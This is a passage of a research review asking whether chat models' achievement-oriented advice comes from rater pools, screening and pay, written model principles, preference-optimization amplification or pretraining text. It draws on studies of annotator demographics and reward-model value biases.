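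Of the pools in the table, Anthropic's gave raters the most room to apply their own values. Raters chose the subject of each conversation, then picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one when red-teaming. Bai and colleagues let them decide largely by intuition what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. A crowdworker who cared about careers could therefore steer the conversation towards them and reward the reply she liked.

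WebGPT's raters had much less room to apply their own values. They checked first for unsupported information, then whether the answer addressed the core question, and then for extra helpful information, coherence and relevance. They judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. A rater's love of success seems unlikely to affect these judgments.

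Detailed rating criteria can still fail to correct a cultural default. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from an early version of WebGPT about what a wedding looks like. Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. A rater who followed the criteria would have no reason to mark down a well-sourced description of an American wedding.

Instructions to raters may also give a model a trait directly. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by changing the instruction. If they are right, the habit came from the researchers, and any group of raters who followed the instructions might have produced it.

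### Screening and pay

Companies also check whether raters judge as the researchers would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater might have:

- Extension: the rater applies the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to decide.
- Evidence: the rater helps designers find out something, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive.
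- Authority: the rater, as part of a representative group, has a say in how the model should behave.

Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' own answers as a clear sign of extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment rather than their own. OpenAI tested all three of its pools this way. Under extension, a rater who marks down an answer because of her own ideas about success has made a mistake, and the designers may overrule her. A representative pool such as PRISM's is closer to evidence about what a population wants, or to authority if a company agreed to be bound by the result.

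If raters only extend the researchers' judgement, then the researchers' values matter more than the raters'. Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences, and OpenAI's, among those the model learned, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Their paper has a table of the contractors' ages and nationalities but none of the researchers'.

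In practice, the checks were far from strict. Two people who chose at random between two answers would agree half the time.

| Pool | Agreement between raters and researchers | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 77% on one subset, about 73% overall | 72% |
| WebGPT | 74% | 73% |
| InstructGPT | candidates needed about 75% | 73% |
| Anthropic | about 63% | not reported |

Raters can disagree even when they share values, because many of these comparisons are hard. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only 73% of a subset of summaries. Anthropic's low figure may reflect raters' different values, their inattention or the looser instructions, and no published evidence separates these explanations.

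An agreement test is also bad at catching a bias that affects few comparisons. Suppose the choice between two answers depends on how much ambition matters in one pair out of ten, and the researchers choose the more ambitious answer in half of those pairs. A rater who always chooses the more ambitious answer in those pairs, and agrees with the researchers on 78% of the others, has an overall agreement of 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 50% = 75.2%. She passes OpenAI's 75% cutoff, and if many raters share her preference, the reward model can learn it.

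There is some evidence that InstructGPT's screening did little to make raters agree. OpenAI hired a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers, and these raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, more than the screened group did. They also preferred InstructGPT's answers to the untrained model's about as often as the screened raters did. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out ratings from people with poor agreement did not improve their reward model.

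In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. Most of what a reward model learned therefore applied to other members of the team. But all the raters came through the same suppliers and had been answering the same kind of question, so the test can't show what a reward model would have learned from raters with different values.

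Raters who need the work also have a financial reason to set their own views aside and consider which answer the researchers would choose. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest performers.

Workers paid by the task have more reason to hurry. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five red-teaming conversations, and estimated that they could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Some workers reused one template for many attacks, which is an easy way to earn more. People comparing advice under the same pressure might judge it by its length or layout and give little thought to the kind of life it recommends, though the study did not test this.

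### Specialists and models as raters

By 2026, the term "raters" covered a more mixed group. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, list crowdworkers, specialists such as doctors, lawyers and linguists, researchers and their students, and language models. Specialists do high-quality work but are scarce and expensive, so companies use them for tasks that need their knowledge. Crowdworkers remain cheap and quick to recruit at scale. Gordon works for Prolific, which supplies raters and so has an interest in how people see the trade.

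Eckman and colleagues describe crowdworkers as younger, more educated and poorer than the population. Citing the InstructGPT paper, they add that people in the global South often do this work for clients in the global North. Hiring specialists makes the pool even more educated, but schooling is only weakly linked to Achievement. A doctor who checks whether an answer gives the right dose also has little chance to express a view on ambition, though she would have more if the company asked her which of two replies to an exhausted medical student was better.

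Language models now also do part of the rating. *Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic in December 2022 (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues), describes one method. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written principle, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices instead of human judgements to train the next model. In the first version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the model supplied those for harmlessness.

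Replacing human raters with models doesn't settle whose values count. A model given a vague principle has as much room to choose as a person would, and it may draw on preferences from its training text or from earlier raters. Eckman and colleagues warn that models share some human failings, such as favouring whichever option comes first, and can do badly on subjective tasks. People who check a model's suggested label also tend to accept it too readily. A company could therefore truthfully report that humans had approved every label even though a model had made most of the decisions.

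### The principles developers write

Written principles matter more when models do the rating, because developers no longer depend on the intuitions of thousands of human raters. These principles are also public, unlike most instructions to human raters. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

Anthropic tried to counter a Western bias directly in its 2023 constitution. The document drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and under some of its principles the model was to prefer the answer least likely to offend people outside the West, or people from less industrialized, rich or capitalistic cultures. These principles cover harm and offence, not achievement, so a model could follow them and still answer every question about how to spend a free year with a list of targets.

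The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 covers what people want from their lives in more detail. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look past the literal request to the user's deeper goals, respect choices Claude would not make itself, and care about the user's long-term flourishing. It discourages dependence the user would not endorse on reflection. It also states that people who can finish their work faster are often better able to direct their own lives. In Schwartz's terms, this is closer to Self-Direction than to Achievement.

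In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models to help users reach their goals, respect users' autonomy and not pursue an agenda of their own. Both companies start from the user's aims, and neither asks its models to teach that success is what makes a life good.

Yet a model that always looks for the user's goal and the best way to reach it will often sound achievement-oriented in the broad sense. If a user mentions that she has started painting, a model trained on such principles might ask what she hopes to accomplish, though she may only want to tell someone about it. Concern for her long-term wellbeing should favour a reply that lets her enjoy painting without a goal. The documents leave this balance to the judgement of whichever person or model compares the replies.

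## Do raters' backgrounds change what a model learns to value?

Raters' backgrounds can affect a model only if people from different groups rate answers differently and the model learns those differences in training. Researchers have found evidence of both, although most differences between groups are small. Nearly all of this work concerns offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities, so it applies to achievement-oriented values only by analogy.

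### Do groups rate differently?

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited samples that matched the American population in age, sex and race. Participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, rewrote emails to be more polite, and answered reading-comprehension questions.

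In the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive on average than White participants did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did people with different levels of education. People with graduate degrees did score higher on reading comprehension, but that task measures skill more than taste. Education, the trait that commercial rater pools most clearly share, therefore made no clear difference in the task closest to judging a chatbot's answer.

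In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to judge 600 texts, half for the social acceptability of everyday actions and half for hate speech. They then correlated each group's average judgements with the labels in existing datasets and with the output of several models. The social acceptability labels came from a dataset called Social Chemistry.

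| Group | Judgements | Correlation with dataset labels | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Confucian" (East Asian) countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| People with a college education | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| People with a high-school education | 2,183 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
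| People with a PhD | 709 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Santy and colleagues found that datasets and models agree most with young, White, college-educated people from English-speaking countries. Datasets also matched the kind of people who had originally labelled them, which must be true for the rater explanation to hold.

However, some of these gaps probably arise because the groups gave different numbers of judgements. Averaging over more people reduces noise, which raises the average's correlation with other measures. The English-speaking group gave about 28 judgements per text and the African-Islamic group about one. Suppose that any two people's judgements correlate at 0.5 and that both groups' true agreement with the dataset is 0.77. The measured correlations would then be 0.76 for the first group and 0.54 for the second, which match the table. The number of judgements could also explain most of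 the gap between people with a college education and people with PhDs. It cannot explain the East Asian result, since that group gave fewer than two judgements per text and still matched GPT-4 as well as English speakers did.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare advice, which neither earlier study did. A rater's idea of a good life would matter most in such comparisons. They wrote 2,262 short dilemmas in which a user asks which of two things to do, and collected about 23,000 choices from 550 people. In each dilemma, one option expressed one of four traits (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness), and the other went against that trait.

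Different groups of raters made similar choices. American and English raters both picked the assertive option in 49% of cases and the empathetic option in 42%. Men and women differed by at most two percentage points. In one of the larger differences, raters under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

These averages could hide disagreement about particular dilemmas. If Americans preferred assertiveness at work and English people preferred it with neighbours, both groups could still average 49%. Most raters also came from the United States and Britain, so the study provides little evidence about the Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Achievement was not among the four traits. The closest was impulsiveness, which includes putting the present before the future. One example in the instructions is a choice between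 spending savings on a year of travel and putting them into a pension, but a person could choose the pension out of caution without caring about success.

### Predicting a single rater

Differences between group averages reveal little about individual members. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, two of them from POPQUORN, with 147,297 judgements of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 American annotators. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict the rating each person gave a text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the person's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

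For people whose other ratings the model had seen in training, demographics improved its predictions a little and identification numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number brought no further gain. For new people, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographics had helped at all with familiar annotators. The gains were largest for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared. The model was using rare profiles to identify individuals, and had learned very little about how groups such as older women with degrees rate texts.

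This result is compatible with the group differences in POPQUORN. Suppose a user asks how to spend a free summer, and one answer recommends earning a qualification while the other recommends resting. Members of group A prefer the first, achievement-framed answer 60% of the time, and members of group B prefer it 50% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of each, someone who always guesses that the rater prefers the qualification will be right 55% of the time. Knowing each rater's group would not improve this, because the best guess is still right for 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Demographics can therefore be useless for predicting individuals' preferences even when the groups differ by ten percentage points.

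Training depends on the average preference of the whole pool, so a model can pick up a difference that isn't visible in individual raters. Orlikowski and colleagues' finding is still evidence against the idea that a company can infer its raters' tastes from their ages and degrees.

### How a reward model combines its raters

Researchers call the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices the Bradley–Terry rule, and it also works backwards. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the scores that fit their choices best satisfy

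*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The reward model is not given the raters' identities, so it learns one gap for the whole pool, which depends on how many raters belong to each group.

| Share of group A in the pool | Share preferring the achievement-framed answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

When group A grows from 50% to 80% of the rater pool, overall support for the achievement-framed answer rises by only three percentage points, but the reward gap grows by more than 50%.

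Ten percentage points probably overstates the difference between groups in how often they prefer an achievement-framed answer. Suppose that liking such an answer correlates with raters' Achievement scores at 0.3, the threshold in Han and colleagues' test, and that preferences follow a bell curve. A pool 15 years younger than the population would score about 0.21 standard deviations higher on Achievement. If the population split evenly, that pool would prefer the achievement-framed answer about 52.5% of the time. The earlier estimate put American students of the early 1990s 0.54 standard deviations above students worldwide, which gives about 56%. A difference of ten points would require groups 0.84 standard deviations apart.

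### From a small gap to a uniform answer

Such differences would hardly matter if models reproduced their raters' preferences in proportion, so that a 55% preference led to 55% of answers. Preference optimization usually exaggerates them. When developers maximize reward minus a penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies the starting odds of answer A over answer B by

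e^((*r*_A − *r*_B) / β).

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the finished model recommends the qualification this often:

| Penalty β | Pool with 50% from group A | Pool with 80% from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 99.8% |

When the penalty β is 1, the model's answers match the split among its raters. Developers often set the penalty much lower, which turns a slight majority among raters into an almost uniform answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on the extreme case, called preference collapse, in which training disregards minority preferences altogether.

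With a low penalty, the pool's make-up matters most when it changes which answer gets the majority of choices. Suppose group B prefers the achievement-framed answer only 45% of the time. With equal numbers from both groups, 52.5% of choices favour that answer, and at β = 0.1 the model gives it 73% of the time. If group A shrinks to a fifth of the pool, the share of choices favouring it falls 4.5 points to 48%, and the share of the time the model gives it falls 42 points to 31%.

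The starting model matters just as much, so two companies with identical raters could end up with different models. If the starting model recommends the qualification only 20% of the time, the evenly mixed pool raises that to 65% instead of 88% at β = 0.1.

All of these figures are for an ideal case. Real reward models learn from noisy choices between different pairs of answers and have to generalize to new ones. A 52.5% preference might be too small to distinguish from the noise, or the reward model might attribute it to something else the preferred answers share, such as length. Developers also stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

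Taubenfeld and colleagues found the pattern that exaggeration would produce. They asked each of 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times and told it to commit to one option. On dilemmas where people split about evenly, a model's own answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models by different developers, one from each, agreed more than 83% of the time. But they tested only finished models, so the uniformity could come from pretraining or fine-tuning as well as from raters' choices.

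Their study also weakens the questionnaire evidence on how highly models value achievement. All 25 models described themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but in dilemmas that divided people, most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. What models say about achievement could likewise differ from what they advise. In one published example, a user learns that a colleague is spreading lies about the user's work ethic. Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go and disproving the rumours through high-quality work, whereas 80% of people favoured confronting the colleague. This is a single case, and the model may have been avoiding conflict rather than promoting hard work.

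### Do preference datasets favour achievement?

If raters rewarded achievement, the answers they chose should reflect it. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in three public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and a set of instructions with GPT-4's answers. They labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data by hand, using seven categories drawn from philosophy journals, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

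None of the seven categories is achievement, but several include related values. "Wisdom/Knowledge" includes excellence, competence, discipline and diligence. "Information Seeking" includes efficiency and "interest achievement", and "Well-being/Peace" includes prosperity and wealth. These categories also contain much that has nothing to do with success. For instance, Obi and colleagues give a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as an example of Wisdom/Knowledge.

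Wisdom/Knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets, at about 34% of Anthropic's data, 67% of the GPT-4 set and 78% of WebGPT. People mostly ask chatbots for information, and the labels largely reflect what they asked, so these shares don't show a preference for competence and diligence.

Comparing chosen with rejected answers is more relevant because it could show what raters preferred. Only the Anthropic data allowed this comparison. Wisdom/Knowledge accounted for 33.84% of chosen and 33.71% of rejected conversations, and Information Seeking for 31.71% and 31.82%. These shares are almost identical, so at first sight raters did not favour either value.

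But the method was unlikely to detect a preference. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in a long conversation it may have read the same text twice. Each conversation also received only one label, so two replies about a career could both count as Information Seeking even if one urged the user to aim for the top and the other suggested working less. Obi and colleagues' audit therefore neither supports nor rules out a preference for achievement among Anthropic's raters.

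### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Researchers can also test reward models directly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) paired questions from American opinion surveys with every possible answer and had seven open reward models score each pair. Elle then converted the scores into a distribution over the answers and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The seven reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 were also among the closer matches. Wightman and colleagues found the opposite pattern in finished models. If commercial reward models resembled these seven, raters' preferences would be an unlikely source of the finished models' tilt toward more educated people.

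The result for education is less reliable than it sounds, because the seven models agreed much less on how to rank education groups (average rank correlation 0.42) than income groups (0.91). The conversion from scores to opinions may also favour some groups. If a reward model scores all the answers about equally, the conversion produces a nearly even distribution, which is closest to groups whose members are evenly divided. Those groups would then seem well represented even though the model scarcely favours any answer.

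Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, but this rarely improved the match. The models rank groups similarly, which suggests that they share a source of bias. That source may not be their raters, because reward models are built on base models and can inherit their preferences, as the next section explains. Elle collected most of the data in 2024 and reports no separate result for achievement.

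### Experiments that change the raters

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, on feedback from different people, and compare the results. Ali and colleagues did this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. The participants rated the toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness of answers from a shared collection of 1,761 prompts and answers about gender-related topics.

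Men judged the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives judged them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. In POPQUORN, by contrast, men and women rated offensiveness alike. Ali and colleagues chose texts about gender, and people may disagree more when a text concerns their own group. By that reasoning, raters' views on success would matter most in conversations about careers and ambition, and very little in requests to fix a spreadsheet.

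Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters separately on each group's ratings. Each pair of groups contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

| What changed | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
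| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point instead of yes/no ratings | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Training on toxicity ratings instead of no training | Toxicity | −0.242 |

With the texts and the method fixed, all three changes of raters had statistically significant effects on the models. This is good evidence that the second link in the rater explanation can hold. However, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings did not become more emotionally aware, so raters can pass on one of their values without passing on the rest.

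The table also shows that using every rating instead of the majority vote reduced toxicity more than twice as much as replacing male raters with female raters did. How a company combines ratings can therefore matter more than whom it hires, although this comparison covers only raters' gender and the model's toxicity.

Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but their ratings produced models with less of it. A plausible reason is that raters who are satisfied with most answers give the model little information about what to improve. If so, the models did not simply copy the raters' own level of emotional awareness. The same could happen with achievement, since raters who find ambition in every answer might teach a model less about it than raters who notice when it is missing.

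Ali and colleagues did not measure achievement. They also describe both countries in their experiment as WEIRD-dominant, so it cannot show what would change if a company replaced Western raters with non-Western ones.

Diverse raters also need varied answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset built to offer such answers, and argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences at all. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the paper found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries, and it proposed sampling more varied answers as a remedy. The work aims to help developers represent diverse preferences in general, so it does not settle how much weight people or models give to achievement.

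This limit could hide an effect of raters' values. If both replies to the retired bus driver set him a language to learn and a weekly target, a rater who thinks he should just enjoy the winter can't express that view. A company could replace all its raters and the model would still set targets, because the achievement-oriented values were already in the model that wrote the replies.

Researchers could test achievement by combining the two approaches. They would write pairs of replies that differ in how much they stress success, ask people who score high and low on Schwartz's Achievement value to choose between them, and train one model on each group's choices. Grouping people by this value would give a much stronger contrast than grouping them by age or nationality. The upper and lower halves of a population on Achievement are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.21 for a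 pool 15 years younger than average. If the value and the ratings had a correlation of 0.3, the upper half would prefer the success-oriented reply about 60% of the time and the lower half about 40%. If even these two groups produced nearly identical models, the much smaller differences between real rater pools would be unlikely to explain achievement-oriented advice.

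## Do the values come from the pretraining text?

A model learns from an enormous body of text before any rater sees its answers. If that text favours achievement, the model could too, whoever rates it later. This explanation requires that WEIRD people wrote most of the text, which is easy to show, and that the text gave models their values, which is much harder to show. The best evidence on the second point is a 2026 study that traces reward models' preference for certain words back to pretraining, though those words concern agency in general and not only success.

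### Who wrote the text?

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) compared each language's share of the world's websites with its share of native speakers.

| Language | Native speakers (% of world population) | Websites (% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.69 | 49.7 |
| Spanish | 6.17 | 5.9 |
| German | 1.17 | 5.4 |
| Mandarin | 11.62 | 1.2 |
| Hindi | 4.32 | 0.04 |
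| Hausa | 0.67 | 0.0001 |

English has over a thousand times as many websites per native speaker as Hindi. Many Indians write in English, so not all English text is Western. A count of websites also doesn't show how many words each site holds or how much of that text a developer uses. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Kazemi and colleagues quote, confirms that most of that model's pretraining data was in English.

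Developers have also relied on a few sources that they regard as especially good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who writes them. Wikipedia has more male than female editors and few from rural areas, and seven of the ten people mentioned most in its English edition are American presidents. In one large collection of e-books, the most common authors are American and British, and many of them write romances, mysteries and children's books. A third source is web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In an open copy, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* head the list.

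In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Young men tend to score slightly higher than other people on Achievement, but Reddit's users only chose these pages, and journalists wrote many of them.

What a text praises does not always match what its writer values. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves. About three-quarters belonged to organizations. Of the individuals, 78% named at least one social role, often an occupation. Someone describing herself to possible clients has good reason to stress her accomplishments, even if she cares little about success. Web text might therefore praise achievement more than its writers value it, although Lucy and colleagues did not measure this.

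### What quality filters keep

Much of the web is advertising, boilerplate and computer code, so developers use automatic filters to pick out pages worth training on. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier that scored pages by how much they resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

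Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. Each factor alone had a small effect, but the effects add up. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices, was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. For example, two schools might be the same size and type but in different places. The first is in a wholly urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000. The second is in a county that is 80% rural, in a neighbourhood where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. By Gururangan and colleagues' estimates, the first school's articles would score about 11 points higher on average.

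An article's subject could affect its score more than the school's social setting did. School size, local wealth and the other social factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about sport scored 25 points higher, and those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, so "quality" mostly meant resemblance to a certain kind of published writing.

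Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters from this period on their websites, some for quality and some for detecting English. The quality filters mostly selected pages by topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from northern Europe, partly because it misclassified names of products and places as another language. But a country's economic output had no significant relationship with its pages' scores, so these filters did not simply favour rich countries.

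The effect of filters on text about achievement is hard to predict. One widely used set of rules removed unusually few pages by executive coaches, but also unusually few by counsellors and psychotherapists. When Lucy and colleagues used a classifier to remove the 10% of pages that looked least like Wikipedia, they lost 16% of the pages about marketing. The classifier gave its highest scores disproportionately to pages about research and universities. A corpus filtered this way would contain a smaller share of marketing and a larger share of scholarship, but not necessarily more or less text about success.

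Newer filters define quality differently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) presents a large open corpus of English web text and a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, selected for educational content. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), its makers built the classifier that selects this content from ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The classifier keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a strict threshold and 5.4 trillion at a looser one. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes another recent method, which scores pages for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

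Developers do not always want the most educational text they can get. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that a small model did better on academic tests when trained on FineWeb-Edu, and better on two tests of common sense when trained on a corpus with more conversational writing. The developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% of the more conversational corpus.

Using a chat model as the judge makes the text and rater explanations harder to separate. Raters' choices may have helped shape which pages that model rates highly, and its ratings determine which pages the next model learns from. A preference could therefore pass from raters into a later model's pretraining even if no rater compares the later model's answers.

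This evidence makes it very likely that educated, English-speaking people are over-represented in pretraining text. However, none of these studies measured achievement values in the text itself, and schooling is only weakly linked to valuing achievement.

### Does more text make for a better match?

If models take their values from text, they should represent a country's values better when its people have written more of the text online. Kazemi and colleagues tested this with 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in each language and told the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the country's real average by at least half of that average.

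The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rate and 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest websites than for those with the most. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI relied less on web text for GPT-4o, but they had no access to either model's training data.

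Their definition of an error is a weakness. On a ten-point scale, a model that is two points off makes an error if the real average is 4 but not if it is 8, so a country where people tend to give low answers will seem harder to represent. Languages with many websites also mostly belong to rich countries, so it is hard to credit the text alone.

The results are least informative about achievement. The models' error rates were clearly higher for languages with few websites on security, ethical norms and political systems, but on most other topics, including economic values, the rates were similar for both groups of languages. Kazemi and colleagues also told the models whom to imitate, so they measured what the models knew about each country, not which values a model expresses when nobody names a country.

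A better test would change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* comes close. It compares the original Llama 2 with six versions that another team had trained further on a mixture of English and one other language: Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. It gives all seven models the same fine-tuning, then asks them to answer survey questions as people from various countries. The extra text made the models better at imitating people who speak the added language, though the gains were uneven. Text can therefore change how well a model represents a population's values, but this study, too, tested imitation.

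### Scoring words as answers

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of pretraining. Developers make a reward model by training a pretrained language model to score answers, so the reward model might keep preferences that its raters never expressed.

To find such preferences, Christian and colleagues used a method from their 2025 paper. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. Sorting the scores ranks the answers from best to worst without relying on random sampling. In the 2025 paper, the underlying language model was associated with over a quarter of the variation in how much ten reward models' rankings differed. One developer had used the same preference data to build two reward models, one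 on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

The 2026 study gave stronger evidence for this, using ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. To save computation, Christian and colleagues scored only nouns from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure agency and communion in text. Agency words include "success", "skills" and "capability", and communion words include "love", "friends" and "relationships". Of the 54 prompts, 27 asked for the best thing and 27 for the worst. The prompts in each set differ only in wording, such as "best", "greatest" or "most good", and "ever", "in the world" or "of all time". This makes the results less dependent on any one phrasing, but the prompts still cover only two questions.

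When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that scored certain words highly in any context would rank them high both times. That seems to have happened with words about authority, loyalty and sanctity from another dictionary in the same study, which showed the same pattern for best and worst.

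The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the Llama-based models would favour agency more than a random ranking from the Gemma-based models a little over 60% of the time.

Christian and colleagues also looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens from the whole vocabulary that the two families share.

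| Average number in the top ten | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion ("Love", "Compassion") | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency ("Freedom", "Opportunity") | 0 | 2.33 |
| Neither | 5 | 4 |

Larger models might prefer communion regardless of family. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so size could explain the difference. The next part of the study makes this unlikely.

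### The same split before any rating

Christian and colleagues then tested the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had trained to act as assistants, showed the same split as the reward models. So did the base versions, which had only been pretrained. No rater had compared answers from the base versions, so raters can't have caused the difference between them, except through chatbot text in the models' pretraining corpora.

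To see which words separate the two families most, Christian and colleagues turned the mathematics of preference optimization around. Normally, developers start with a model and a reward and end up with a new model. Given two existing models, one can instead work out the reward that would turn the first into the second. For each token, it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The trouble is that this ratio can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability:

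score = ½(*p* + *q*) · (ln *q* − ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability under Gemma and *q* the probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.2 and Llama gives it 0.6, the score is 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the logarithm is over six times as large, but the score is only about 0.0000035.

They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

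In the comparison of the small Gemma and Llama chat models on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest (0.50) among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest (−0.39), just above a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with size. A difference in size between the families therefore can't fully explain the result.

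### Can preference data remove the difference?

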